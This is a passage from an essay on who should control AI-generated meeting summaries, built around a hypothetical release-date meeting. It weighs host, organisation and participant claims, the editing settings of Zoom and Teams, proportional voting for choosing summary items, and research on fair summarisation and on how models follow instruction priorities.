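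### What lawyers advise about the wording

In its 2025 advice, White & Case recommends sorting meetings by type and considering handwritten or other manual minutes for the riskiest. For the rest, it recommends having a reviewer correct misattributions and label drafts as AI-generated and subject to review. These steps mostly serve accuracy, but the firm also observes that transcripts preserve side comments and half-finished thoughts that minutes traditionally leave out, and that a complete record can make directors less willing to speak openly.

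Other lawyers go further and advise against AI note-taking altogether. One reason, according to the ABA Journal's *Use humans, not AI, to take meeting notes, attorneys say*, is that AI lacks discretion and will write down jokes, inaccurate statements and offhand comments. Doug Raymond, a partner at Faegre Drinker Biddle & Reath, told the *New York Times* that minutes that reach a courtroom should be accurate and have "the emphasis that the board would like".

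Raymond concedes that accurate minutes need not be neutral, since the board still chooses what to emphasize. A judge who reads such minutes is reading the board's account of itself, written partly with a judge in mind. The same distinction between accuracy and selection separates the four March summaries, and Raymond openly leaves the selection to the people whose conduct the minutes describe.

This view is easier to defend for a board's minutes than for a summary of the March meeting. Minutes record what a board did as a body, and directors who dislike the emphasis can normally object before the board adopts them. Lawyers and judges also know who produces minutes. In the March meeting, the emphasis attributed to the company would come from Dana, from a more senior manager, or from a lawyer who had not been there. Hana's colleagues might also assume that a summary labeled as AI-generated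 was neutral, even after a person had edited it.

An unedited draft would not be neutral, because a model that puts decisions first already favors Dana, as the fact-ranking system described earlier illustrates. The case for the organization is that someone has to choose the emphasis, and the company at least bears the consequences. But others bear them too, since Farah may have to answer for the tests if the release fails.

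White & Case's point about open discussion also depends on who chooses what to leave out. Farah might speak more freely knowing that the summary would omit a passing doubt. But if Farah raised the test date as a formal warning, omitting it would give Farah less reason to speak up. Neither Dana nor the company can always tell which effect an omission would have without asking the speaker.

### When the host and the company disagree

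A host who edits the summary is editing an account of their own performance. Dana might write, "Dana led the team to agreement on 1 March." That sentence doesn't help the company and may harm it, because other departments will plan around an agreement that did not exist. Hosts will be more tempted to flatter themselves if managers use meeting records to judge staff. Thomas and Pregasen report that some assistants can already produce engagement scores and performance ratings for employees. A manager who also relied on Dana's summary would credit Dana with a decision and give Farah no credit for the warning.

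The company has its own reasons to change the text. Its lawyer might want "Open risk: tests end 20 March" removed, because a client could later use the line to prove that the company had known of a problem. Dana might want to keep it to show that a late release was not a surprise. The engineering department needs it to reschedule the tests. The company therefore has several interests, and giving it control does not settle which should prevail. In practice, the decision may go to whoever runs the software settings or advises on legal risk, who may know nothing about the tests.

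Removing the warning could also hurt the company in a dispute. If a transcript survives, or Goran has kept notes, an opponent can compare them with the edited summary. White & Case warn that such discrepancies can undermine credibility. The omission could look worse than the warning, since it would suggest that the company knew about the problem and tried to hide it.

The test proposed earlier for omissions limits the emphasis either party may choose. "Target: ship 1 March" on its own would lead many readers to believe that nobody in the meeting saw an obstacle to the date, and the recording contradicts that. Dana or the company may fairly decide where the warning appears, how long it is, and perhaps whether it names Farah, but leaving it out makes the summary misleading, whoever has the right to edit.

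### Meetings between two organizations

Hana's employer also pays her to attend, will make plans based on what she heard, and may have to defend those plans later. If these are good reasons for Dana's company to control the record, they are equally good reasons for Hana's employer to control it.

The software instead gives control to whichever side hosts. Zoom keeps the summary in the host's storage location, under the retention rules of the host's account, and by default sends Hana nothing. Stony Brook's staff cannot send summaries to outside guests through Zoom. In Google Meet, Hana would see the notes attached to the calendar event but could not open them under the default setting. Google's *Calendar & Meet settings for "take notes for me"* adds that external guests cannot start or stop the notes. If Hana had sent the invitation, her side would have this control, even if the five people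 had said the same things.

Hana's employer could use its own notetaker, but the host's organization may object. VCU, for example, approves only Zoom's own AI for note-taking in its Zoom meetings, because it considers other companies' products invasive and insecure. That is a reasonable security policy, but it leaves an outside organization without an AI record unless the host shares one.

One practical reason for not sharing a summary is that it can create "awkward false expectations". Chump (2025), a Zoom user, therefore wanted summaries to be available to hosts or colleagues but not to other participants. Dana might worry that a line about 1 March would look like a promise to the client. But Hana heard Dana say "let's aim for the 1st" and may report the date to her employer anyway. A sentence such as "1 March is a target, and tests currently end on 20 March" would manage her expectations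 better than not sharing the summary.

Each organization has a good claim to control its own internal notes. Dana's company doesn't need to consult Hana before recording which engineer will reschedule the tests, and Hana's employer can record its doubts about the supplier. But neither has a good claim to decide alone how to record what the two sides told each other about the release date. A short shared account of those points, which both sides see before either treats it as final, would respect both organizations' claims. It would also show them where their versions differ while people still remember the meeting.

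### Whether responsibility justifies the authority

Giving Dana control of the summary adds to the influence Dana already had from calling the meeting, proposing the date and having the last word. Farah could answer Dana during the discussion but, on Zoom's default settings, does not see the summary. A model following the rule, mentioned earlier, against favoring junior people over senior ones would not help if Farah and Dana wanted different wording. Host control therefore makes corrections hardest for the people most likely to need them.

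The same arrangement exists in classrooms, where the gap in authority is wider. According to UCLA's *Zoom Enhancement*, an update in June 2026 lets faculty and teaching assistants edit summaries of class sessions and decide whether students get them, which gives instructors "greater control over what is shared with students". Much of that control is useful, since a teacher can correct a garbled explanation before students learn it. But the teacher could also remove a student's comment that pointed out a mistake in the lecture.

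Defenders of the host's authority can reply that it comes with duties. Smith College requires the host to check the summary for accuracy, and UNC requires the host to remove sensitive information before distributing it. If a bad summary causes harm, the institution knows who is responsible. A participant who edited the summary would not have these duties. This is a serious argument against letting everyone edit freely, and it explains why organizations want a named owner.

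However, these duties are owed mainly to the institution. None of these guides requires the host to include an objection or to show participants the draft. La Salle University's *Zoom AI Companion Services* comes closest to giving participants a say, since it tells hosts not to use the AI features if anyone objects. But it also lets the host refuse a request to turn them off, and a participant who still objects has to leave. Farah would therefore have some influence over whether a summary is made, but not over its contents.

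Dana is also accountable in practice only if Farah and Goran can read the summary and check it against surviving evidence. A company could make both possible and still have a single editor by sending the edited summary to everyone who attended and keeping the transcript for a few weeks. If it instead kept Zoom's default of sending the summary only to the host, and deleted transcripts at once, Dana would still be responsible for the record, but the others would find it almost impossible to correct Dana's mistakes.

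## The view that the summary belongs to everyone who took part

Sending Dana's edited summary to everyone would help Farah and Goran find mistakes, but Dana would still decide whether to fix them. A third view is that the summary belongs to all five people, because it describes what they all did. On this view, hosting the meeting gives Dana no special right to decide how the summary reports Farah's words.

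### Why named people have a claim

A shared summary attaches tasks, positions and promises to named people, and readers act on it. If Eli's task list gives Farah a deadline that nobody agreed to, the mistake could harm Farah much more than Eli. Participants also know best what they themselves meant. Each of them therefore has a claim to a fair account of their own part, regardless of who hosted the meeting or switched on the assistant.

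A second argument is that a group can be bound only by an account it accepts. This applies to promises and joint decisions, which depend on people's consent, but not to orders. Dana may have the authority to order Farah to finish the tests by 1 March, and a summary could accurately record that order even if Farah disliked it. But the order would not mean that Farah had promised to meet the date.

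Some organizations ask people to accept an account of what they said. A template letter from the UK's Post Office (2025), released by a public inquiry, comes with two copies of interview notes that summarize a voice recording. The Post Office asks the recipient to sign one copy to confirm that they agree with the notes. A recipient who disagrees can number the places to change and list the proposed wording on a separate sheet. The Post Office also sends the recording so the recipient can check the notes against it.

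The procedure seems fair as written, but a signature is weak evidence that someone agrees with the notes when the other side has much more power. The inquiry concerned the Post Office's wrongful prosecution of people who ran its branches. Someone who fears losing their livelihood might sign notes they think are unfair. Farah has far less at stake, but a junior engineer might also accept a manager's wording to avoid an argument.

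### Minutes as a contract

The best-known evidence for this view comes from *Analysing Meeting Records*, a 2005 workshop paper by Whittaker, Laban and Tucker, published in 2006. They found that people at work create public records, which are "a collectively negotiated contract of decisions and commitments", and personal records, which they use to remember what to do and why it came up.

*User requirements for meeting support technology*, a review chapter by Lalanne and Popescu-Belis, describes the setting and method of a 2008 article by Whittaker and other researchers that probably reports the same fieldwork. The researchers followed one core team at each of two UK companies, a mail delivery company and a software services company. They observed a series of meetings at each and interviewed about a dozen people, which let them see how a team used the record of one meeting in the next.

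Only 56 percent of the meetings had minutes. The software company took them more often, possibly because its meetings involved promises about the services it would deliver. Both sides thought it useful to have a record of decisions and commitments. The March meeting is similar, since Hana's employer will make plans around the release date.

This is good evidence that colleagues can treat a shared record as an agreement, though it comes from only two teams and does not show that everyone had an equal part in negotiating the text. Some of the minutes were inaccurate, and some left out politically sensitive information. Negotiation may have caused some of those omissions, if people agreed on a text by dropping whatever they could not settle.

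When a meeting had no minutes, team members relied on the manager's notes if they could get them, or combined several people's personal notes. AI can now produce a shared summary of almost any meeting, including many for which nobody would have written minutes. Colleagues may treat these summaries as contracts even though nobody has negotiated them, but this is an inference from the finding about human minutes.

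### Shared notes in Microsoft Teams

Microsoft Teams offers something close to a jointly owned summary. Its Copilot assistant answers each user privately, but Facilitator, an AI agent that takes notes during the meeting, shows its answers to everyone, according to Microsoft. Microsoft says any participant from within the organization can edit the notes during and after the meeting. Changes appear automatically for everyone on the invitation. There seems to be some demand for joint editing, since five of the seven employees in the Microsoft recap study wanted it.

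Live notes let people clear up a misunderstanding while they are still talking. If "Decision: ship 1 March" appeared on the screen, Farah could ask whether Dana had really decided to ship before the tests ended. Readers would learn more from Dana's answer than from either person's memory a week later. Community Tool Box's *Capturing What People Say*, a guide from the University of Kansas, recommends visible working notes partly for this reason. It suggests that the note-taker read out the wording of a decision and ask if it is accurate.

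The table shows what three people in the March meeting could do in Teams, assuming that Dana is the organizer and has a Copilot license, and that Farah is not a presenter and has no license.

| Person | Turn Facilitator on or off | See the notes | Edit the notes | Email the AI summary to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Farah | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hana | No | No | No | No |

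According to Microsoft, Farah can edit the notes without a license, so the company does not have to buy one for everyone who needs to correct them. Hana, as an outside guest, has less access. Microsoft's guide to meeting notes says external attendees cannot open or edit them, and its instructions for administrators say Facilitator does not support external meetings at all. Hana can still receive a summary by email, but one person controls its text. Teams drafts the message, and the organizer, a co-organizer or a presenter can edit it before sending it, according to Microsoft.

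Insiders have less control than the right to edit suggests. The Teams meeting recap includes the shared notes and a separate AI summary based on the full transcript, so if Farah corrects the notes, the correction may not reach the summary. Like Zoom, Teams can also produce a summary without keeping a transcript to check it against, according to Microsoft. In a multilingual meeting, Facilitator takes notes only on what people say in one selected language, so an account meant to belong to everyone would omit an objection made in another language.

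Equal editing rights also do not settle disagreements. Farah can add the test date, and Dana can take it out again.

In Slack, anyone in a huddle (a quick call) can stop or delete the AI notes, and everyone in the call gets a notification. Afterward the notes go to the whole channel, including people who were not on the call. Salesforce's *Work Smarter with Slack AI* tells users to check the notes and edit them as they see fit.

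Deletion fits poorly with shared ownership, because one person can remove a record that the other four need. Turning off Facilitator fits better, because it stops new notes but keeps existing ones. Windows Latest's *Microsoft Teams update with meeting notes* (2026) reported in July that Microsoft also planned a single switch for all meeting AI features, available to organizers and participants but not to guests.

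### What an account for everyone would contain

Such an account would first separate decisions from proposals. In Community Tool Box's example, a group discusses extending its evening hours but decides only to try longer hours on Tuesdays for eight weeks. A summary that mentioned only "longer evening hours" would commit the group to more than it had agreed to. The guide warns that automated systems may report a discussion as a decision. A model might make this mistake with Dana's closing words.

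The account would also give the reasons for an objection. A reader who sees "Farah said tests end on 20 March" rather than "Farah had concerns about the date" knows what would have to change. Users seem to want this kind of detail. In a small study described by Lalanne and Popescu-Belis, eight people imagined software that could write public minutes from recordings. They listed the arguments for decisions among the things they most wanted it to include.

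Silence is harder to report, because Eli and Hana may have accepted 1 March or may have assumed that the engineers would sort it out later. *Illusion of Alignment* (2026), a paper on hidden disagreement, includes instructions for an AI system that monitors a conversation for moments when people used similar words or moved on without objecting but may have understood the agreement differently. The system then asks what they mean, since asking whether they agree could produce another "yes". In the March meeting it might ask, "What happens to the tests if we aim for the 1st?" An assistant that writes its summary after everyone has left cannot ask, so it should report only what people said.

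A summary can also overstate disagreement. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026), which deals with summaries of reviews, includes an evaluation of whether a summary implies consensus when opinions are split and whether it exaggerates minority views. "The team agreed on 1 March" would make the first mistake. "The engineers opposed 1 March" would make something like the second, because Farah only gave a date and Goran only briefly agreed.

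With these rules, the March summary could read:

> Dana proposed shipping on 1 March. Farah said tests end on 20 March, and Goran agreed. Dana closed with "let's aim for the 1st", and nobody else said whether they accepted this. It remains open whether the product will ship before the tests end or the tests will move.

The earlier summary for all five people contained most of the same facts. This version also shows the status of each remark and that only Dana stated support for the target. It uses "response" because Farah never said the company should not ship on 1 March. Farah may have meant that, and could say so after reading the draft. But changing the second line to "Farah objected to shipping untested" would be a revision, since Farah did not say it in the meeting. If Farah added a separate, dated comment instead, readers could see the original remark alongside Farah's current view.

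### Equal claims and unequal responsibility

Dana has to deliver the release, Farah and Goran have to do the engineering, and Eli has to talk to the client. It may seem odd to give them all the same claim to the summary. If the release fails, Dana will probably have to explain it to senior managers, while someone who barely spoke may face no consequences.

The reply is that people can have an equal claim to a fair account of their own part without an equal say over the rest. Farah should be able to reject "Farah promised to finish by 1 March", but she has no similar right to reject "Dana set a target of 1 March". If Dana has the authority to set the date alone, the summary should make that clear. According to Community Tool Box, one purpose of a record is to show who had the authority to decide.

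Yang and colleagues' formula gives each person a single priority, but here a person's priority would vary from sentence to sentence. Farah's would be high for a sentence about her own promise and low for one about Dana's target. An assistant would have to work out whom each sentence concerns before deciding whose objection matters most.

Some sentences, such as "Dana overruled Farah", concern two people equally, and the two may disagree about whether the event happened. The summary can avoid the dispute by giving their words in order, as the version above does. Readers can then judge whether Dana overruled Farah or just did not answer. This adds a few words, and it works less well after an hour of argument, when even choosing which words to quote could favor one side.

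### Text that offends nobody

If five people must accept a summary, it could end up containing only what none of them objects to. "The team discussed the release date" is accurate, and neither Dana nor Farah could call it unfair, but nobody could use it to plan a release. The omissions of sensitive material that Lalanne and Popescu-Belis describe suggest that this is a real danger in minutes written by people.

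The danger is greatest if everyone can veto every sentence. If each person can insist on a fair account of their own position but cannot remove anyone else's, disagreement makes the text longer and more specific. Dana could ask to replace "confirmed" with "aim for", and Farah could ask to include the test date, and neither request would remove the other person's position. The group would need to agree only on what each person had said about the release.

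The main drawback of including everyone's position is length. To keep the summary short, it should set out separate positions only where people disagreed or where the text commits someone to something. People who want more context can keep their own notes, as the teams in the study of minutes did.

An AI system may also understate disagreement without any pressure from participants. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well models summarized 1,000 opinions on each of two public questions. All the models represented contributors who thought their opinion differed from that of most people in the US less well than they represented other contributors.

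That result is a reason to check summaries for missing objections, but the problem may be less severe in small meetings. A model summarizing five people has much less to compress than one summarizing 1,000 opinions, and newer models may do better. A head count would not clearly favor Dana either, since two people mentioned or supported the test date and only Dana spoke for 1 March. If a model still left out the tests, the more likely cause would be that Dana was the host or spoke last.

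### Absent people and people talked about

"Everyone who took part" leaves out some people the summary affects. Suppose Dana had said that the tests were late because Ines, a tester on leave, had started them late, and Dana had then suggested that Ines work the following weekend. Ines took no part in the meeting, but the summary might name Ines as the cause of the delay and list the weekend work as Ines's task.

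The argument that people named in a summary should have a say in it applies to Ines as well as Farah. Ines did not hear what Dana said, so cannot correct the account of it, but can dispute whether Dana was right. The summary could keep "Dana said Ines started the tests late" and add Ines's later reply. It should also list the weekend work as a suggestion until Ines accepts it or someone with the authority to assign it does so. Often it is better to leave out the blame. Community Tool Box advises against recording a remark just because it was provocative or memorable, and the team can reschedule the tests without knowing whose fault the delay was.

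Absent people can reply only if they know about the summary. Facilitator mentions absent participants in the meeting chat when people have referred to them several times. This could alert Ines to a task, but Microsoft describes the trigger as the number of references, so one damaging remark might not alert her. The feature also seems to cover only people who were invited to the meeting.

An absent colleague who only needs to catch up has a different claim, which is to a summary that makes sense to someone who wasn't there. Lalanne and Popescu-Belis report that human minutes often had too little detail for this. People who imagined missing a meeting wanted the gist, a list of things to do, and a way to check the minutes against a recording. "Aim for the 1st" would be of little use to them without the words "of March, before the tests end". These readers have good reason to ask for clearer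 wording, but no special right to decide what the summary reports about other people.

Some readers have neither of these claims. Microsoft has made links to the notes of instant (unscheduled) meetings shareable within a company by default. A group may write frankly for five colleagues and later find that the link has reached many more people. Whoever shares the notes should therefore tell participants how widely the notes will be shared before asking them to accept the wording.

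### Speakers who do not want to be named

Attribution protects Farah if the release fails, but it could expose Farah to an angry manager. Goran may prefer not to appear at all. Community Tool Box notes that people may speak differently when they know someone is recording their words, especially if they could face consequences for disagreeing. It advises groups to decide before the meeting whether to include speakers' names with their comments in the record.

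Teams lets users make part of that choice. According to Microsoft, it identifies speakers in captions and transcripts by default, but a user can turn this off before a meeting. The user's words then remain in the transcript without the name. Some people may go unnamed by accident. In *MS Teams Meeting transcription showing organizer and/or attendee as speaker 1*, EZethan asked why the software did not identify them, and another user told EZethan to turn the identification setting on.

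Hiding a speaker's name offers limited protection in a small group. Everyone in the March meeting heard Farah, and colleagues who read "Speaker 1 said tests end on 20 March" might guess that the speaker was an engineer. The setting is more useful against readers outside the group or someone searching old transcripts for a name. Microsoft describes it as covering captions and transcripts, so it may not keep a name out of AI notes, especially if another participant says the name aloud.

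Some software hides the speaker from the group as well. *Can You Say This for Me?* (2026) describes SecondVoice, a prototype AI facilitator that puts a participant's point to the others and is instructed never to reveal who supplied it. In one task for the prototype, a group chooses a university president, and each member has facts about the candidates that the others lack. The group needs those facts more than it needs to know who raised them. Anonymity could still fail if the others can work out who knew a particular fact, as they probably could with Farah's test date.

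Removing a name can also cause viewpoint distortion by presenting Farah's claim about the tests as fact. Writing "A participant said tests end on 20 March" avoids that, but readers then don't know that an engineer made the claim or whom to ask about it.

A reasonable compromise is to let people withhold their names from opinions and warnings, but not from promises, orders or decisions that others must act on. Goran's name could then be removed from the March summary, which would read "Farah said tests end on 20 March, and another participant agreed." Dana's name would have to stay in the line about the target, because the others need to know who set it. If Farah also wanted to be anonymous, the group would have to decide whether the warning was still useful without a name. It probably would be, since anyone can check the test schedule.

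## Whether one summary can serve several people at once

If everyone has a claim to a fair account of their own part, Farah can object to a sentence that misreports her. But a summary that people will read has room for only a few points, and the five people in the March meeting may want to include more than will fit. A person or a rule then has to determine whose points go in.

### The problem in symbols

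The formula from Yang and colleagues makes it easier to see where the views differ. In full, and with *s* for the summary in place of their more general "action", the task is to choose the *s* that makes

Σᵢ *w*ᵢ *U*ᵢ(*s*; *C*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ)

as large as possible, provided that *s* belongs to the set *F*(*C*, Π). As before, *w*ᵢ is person *i*'s priority, or weight, and *U*ᵢ is how well the summary serves that person. Σᵢ adds up the results for everyone the assistant serves. The other symbols are new:

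- *C*ᵢ is the person's private context, such as Eli's jottings.
- *p*ᵢ is the person's authority, such as Dana's right to set a release date.
- *F* is the set of summaries the rules allow. It depends on *C*, the information the group shares, and on Π, the policy that ranks conflicting requests and settles who may learn what.

With weights, a large benefit to Eli can make up for a small loss to Farah, but no benefit can make up for breaking a limit in *F*. If company policy forbids telling Hana what the release will cost, the summary has to omit the figure, even if other people would benefit from it.

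| View | Weights | Limits, besides accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Invoker | Eli 1, everyone else 0 | Eli's choice of who reads it |
| Host | Dana 1, everyone else 0 | The company's settings |
| Organization | The company 1, as a sixth principal; the five people 0 | Rules on confidentiality and retention |
| Participants | Equal, or higher for the person a sentence is about | No unfair account of anyone's own part |

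The participants' claim to a fair account works better as a limit on what the summary can say than as one interest to weigh against others. Otherwise, enough benefit to the other four could justify writing that Farah had promised something she hadn't.

### Five items and three places

Suppose the March meeting produced five points, all true, and the summary has room for three.

| Item | Who wants it included |
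|---|---|
| *a*. The target date is 1 March | Dana, Eli, Hana |
| *b*. The marketing campaign starts on 15 February | Dana, Eli, Hana |
| *c*. The company must formally tell the client by Friday | Dana, Eli, Hana |
| *d*. Tests end on 20 March | Farah, Goran |
| *e*. The team needs a second tester | Farah, Goran |

The simplest measure of *U* is the number of items a person wanted and got. With equal weights, *a*, *b*, *c* scores 9, because three people get three items each. Replacing *c* with *d* lowers the total to 8, so the best summary by this measure includes nothing the engineers wanted. Giving all the weight to either Eli or Dana produces the same three items, so by this measure Farah gets no more under the participants' view than under the invoker's view.

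Changing the weights doesn't produce a compromise either. Items *a*, *b* and *c* each score the combined weight of Dana, Eli and Hana, while *d* and *e* each score the combined weight of Farah and Goran. If the first sum is larger, *a*, *b* and *c* fill the summary. If the second is larger, *d* and *e* are both included and the other three people share the one remaining place. A summary with two items for the larger group and one for the engineers can get the highest score only in an exact tie.

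Proportional approval voting, a method for electing committees, avoids this by changing *U* instead. The first item in the summary that a person wanted counts as 1, the second as 1/2 and the third as 1/3.

| Summary | Simple count | Proportional score |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b*, *c* | 9 | 5.5 |
| *a*, *b*, *d* | 8 | 6.5 |
| *a*, *d*, *e* | 7 | 6 |

If *d* replaces *c*, Dana, Eli and Hana lose 1/3 each, or 1 in total, while the engineers each get a first item, for a total gain of 2. If *e* also replaced *b*, the three would lose another 1/2 each, or 1.5, and the engineers would gain only 1/2 each, or 1. The method therefore gives the engineers one of the three places, close to their proportional share of 1.2 (two fifths of three).

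The method assumes that people gain most from their first item. This seems right for Farah, who would care more about getting the tests mentioned at all than about adding a second point. The assumption is less convincing when items depend on each other. For example, the start of the campaign means little to a reader who doesn't know the release date.

### What a proportional score leaves out

Any two items from the first group combined with any one from the second score 6.5, so the method ranks *a*, *b*, *d* equal with five other summaries. One of those is *a*, *b*, *e*, which gives the target date but not the test date, so it fails the earlier test for misleading omissions.

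That test solves much of the problem here. If any summary that mentions the target must also mention the test date, *a*, *b*, *c* is no longer allowed, and even the simple count gives the engineers a place in the summary. The proportional score matters more for points that a summary can omit without misleading anyone, which may include the second tester.

A lone objector gets less help. If Goran had wanted the same items as Dana, *a*, *b*, *c* would score 7.33 and *a*, *b*, *d* only 7, so Farah's date would drop out. If the software had missed Goran's brief reply and counted no wishes for Goran, the two summaries would tie at 5.5. Whether a release date clashes with the tests doesn't depend on how many people want the clash written down, so serious warnings need a rule about content to protect them, not a vote.

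Voting also cannot settle whether an item is true. If Eli replaced *a* with "the release is confirmed for 1 March", and Dana and Hana liked the change, the false version would score as well as the true one. The accuracy check has to come first, and only items that pass it should compete for places in the summary.

The same goes for wording. "Target", "plan" and "deadline" would all count as item *a* unless someone listed them separately. Whoever writes the list also decides where one item ends and another begins. If the model merged *d* and *e* into "tests end on 20 March and need a second tester", the engineers would get both points in while using only one place. Counting words instead of items would reduce this advantage, but a long item could still crowd out two short ones.

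A set of three items has no order, which matters because many readers will stop after the first line. A step-by-step version of the method produces an order. If the summary opens with the target, which three people want, the test date comes next, because it adds 2 while another item for Dana's group adds only 1.5. The campaign or the client's notice comes third. This order helps readers by putting the two clashing dates side by side.

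Finally, someone has to decide whose wishes count. Hana works for another organization, and Dana's company might not want an outsider's wishes to shape its record. Without Hana, every item has two supporters, so the simple count is 6 for any three items. The proportional score still rules out *a*, *b*, *c*, but it doesn't settle whether the extra place should go to Dana and Eli or to the engineers.

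### Research on proportional summaries

Researchers have begun to apply such methods to summaries, mostly of large collections of opinions. *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) audits one summary of public statements. The researchers sorted the statements into topics by hand and constructed votes from a language model's numerical representations of the statements' meaning. Statements about infrastructure and transit made up 21 percent of the input, but the summary included none of them. Statements about urban planning and the environment made up 16 percent of the input and half the summary, and those about education and youth made up 9 percent of the input and 30 percent of the summary.

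Their voting methods detect such gaps by treating places as things people buy from a budget. If *k* places were split evenly among *n* voters, each voter would pay for *k*/*n* of a place. In the audit, low budgets mostly coincided with poor representation, and they also revealed smaller neglected points, such as calls for better internet and cable television.

A simple version of the idea works for the March meeting. Each place in the summary counts as 1, divided equally among the people who wanted the item. Three places split evenly among five people would give each a share of 0.6. With *a*, *b*, *c*, Dana, Eli and Hana get 1 each and the engineers get nothing. With *a*, *b*, *d*, the first three get 0.67 each and the engineers get 0.5 each. Using this calculation to check a finished summary seems safer than letting a voting rule write one, because a person can then ask whether there is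 a good reason for a gap.

Another approach is to balance the material before the model summarizes it. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) addresses models' tendency to give too much weight to majority opinions when nobody controls the mix in the input. The method selects a small set of opinions that matches the distribution of the whole collection, and the model summarizes only those. The researchers report that the summaries reflect the range of opinions more accurately, and the model has less text to process.

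Both projects deal with statements or opinions, and neither shows how to treat five people who speak for very different lengths of time. If the software counted remarks, Dana would gain influence by repeating the target, and Goran would have almost none. Counting people instead avoids this, but the software must then work out what each of them wanted in the summary. Goran's few words show that he agreed about the tests, but it would be a guess to infer that he wanted a second tester. Asking everyone to tick what they want on a list would be more reliable, though few teams would do it after every meeting.

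The closest research to meeting summaries is *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025), which examines AI summaries of European Parliament debates. Every model tested gave speakers in the middle of a debate too little coverage when it summarized the whole debate at once. Summarizing in stages reduced the effect. Farah and Goran both speak in the middle of the March meeting, although a brief conversation among five people is much easier for a model to summarize than a parliamentary debate.

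Summarizing in stages did not help everyone. Speakers of languages with less training material got less faithful coverage under every method, even when the model worked from the Parliament's official translations. Once the effect of speaking order had shrunk, differences between parties also became visible. Claude models in particular covered contributions from left-of-center parties more fully than those from other parties. A system can therefore give each speaker a fair amount of space and still report some of them less accurately, so it isn't enough to check how much space each speaker gets.

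### How well models follow priorities they are given

Even if the company settled the weights and limits, the assistant would still have to follow them. Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on Muses-Bench, a benchmark with three scenarios, none of which is a summary task.

In the first scenario, people with different levels of authority give conflicting instructions. A chief executive might order the company to stop developing new models while an engineer asks to continue and to post updates on a personal blog. The model first selects which instructions to accept. Its selection score is twice the number of instructions it rightly accepts, divided by the sum of the number it accepts and the number it should have accepted. The score falls if it accepts an instruction it should refuse or refuses one it should accept. A separate score measures whether it carries out the accepted instructions.

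In the second scenario, the model guards confidential material such as a salary database. It must refuse unauthorized people, some of whom lie about their permissions, while still answering authorized ones. In the third, it schedules a meeting and may have to ask people when they are available. The table gives scores out of 100 for six of the models.

| Model | Selecting instructions | Carrying them out | Privacy | Answering authorized users | Scheduling |
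|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.1 | 70.2 | 88.8 | 85.1 | 47.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 |

The best models follow a ranking of instructions well. Privacy is harder to judge from one number. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never revealed a secret, but it often failed to answer people who were entitled to an answer. Claude Sonnet 5 answered more of them, but its privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. Developers have since released stronger models, so these scores probably underestimate what current assistants can do.

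They provide little evidence about whether a model can write a fair summary, because the researchers set the priorities in advance and explicitly left weighing competing preferences to future work. Choosing between the campaign date and the second tester requires that kind of weighing.

Some of their additional experiments are more relevant to meetings. In one, the researchers usually gave the highest authority to someone with a junior job title and told the model that authority came from owning the task. Three of four models did about as well as before, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 6.7 points, which suggests that it partly relied on seniority. A notetaker that also relied on seniority might treat Dana's target as more important than Farah's test date, even if its instructions put Farah in charge of testing.

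In another, a single organizer spoke for everyone in the scheduling scenario, with the same calendars and constraints. Success rose by 15 to 32 points, depending on the model and on how much information it had at the start. Keeping track of several people was harder for these models than scheduling. A summarizer has a related difficulty when it must keep track of the tests as Farah's concern and the client's notice as Eli's, though it can reread the transcript.

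Yang and colleagues warn against using their fixed ranking in a real organization. They say authority should come from explicit policy, such as who owns a task or who has delegated it, and users should be able to contest an assistant's decision. Ranking people by seniority alone could strengthen existing power inequalities. In the March meeting, ranking by task would give Dana priority on the target and Farah priority on the tests. This is close to the participants' view that a person's claim is strongest for sentences about their own part.

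### Developers' published rules

Where a company has set no priorities, an assistant falls back on what its developer trained it to do. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave and ranks instructions by source. Fixed rules come first, followed by OpenAI's system-level instructions, those of the developer who built the application, those of the user, and finally weak defaults. If two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one takes precedence.

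This ranking puts all users at the same level. If Eli typed "leave out the tests" and Goran then typed "include the tests" in the same conversation, the AI would follow Goran's instruction until Eli typed again. Following the latest instruction makes sense when one person changes their mind, but when two people disagree, it favors whoever is more persistent.

People who only speak in the meeting have even less standing. Under the 2025 rules, quoted text, audio and the output of other software carry no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction gives them some. If Farah said aloud, "Please put the test date in the notes", the model should treat the request as part of what happened in the meeting and would have no duty to obey it. That also protects Farah, because Dana could not remove the date by telling the assistant aloud to forget it. But the result is close to the invoker's view, since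 only the participant who is typing can direct the summary.

The company that builds the notetaker can change this because its instructions outrank the user's. It could require every summary to include objections to a stated target, and Eli could not switch that off. The Model Spec therefore lets the company choose any of the four views.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the five values behind the revised version: being faithful to what people intend, keeping harm to a minimum, being honest and transparent, respecting people's agency, and care. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the ranking of instructions has barely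 changed.

Care is the value that comes closest to covering people who gave no instructions. It includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms. Eli's summary clearly affects Farah, and leaving a known objection out of a shared record arguably breaks a professional norm. But attending to someone's circumstances is a looser duty than giving their interests a definite weight, and users still direct the work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer.

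*OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes one of the new examples, in which a user who mentioned a pregnancy in another conversation asks for a message to colleagues about changing restaurants. The message should not reveal the pregnancy. By the same reasoning, a shared summary should not reveal what Eli told the assistant privately. However, the example is about protecting the user's own secret, so it doesn't help when a user wants to leave out what someone else said openly.

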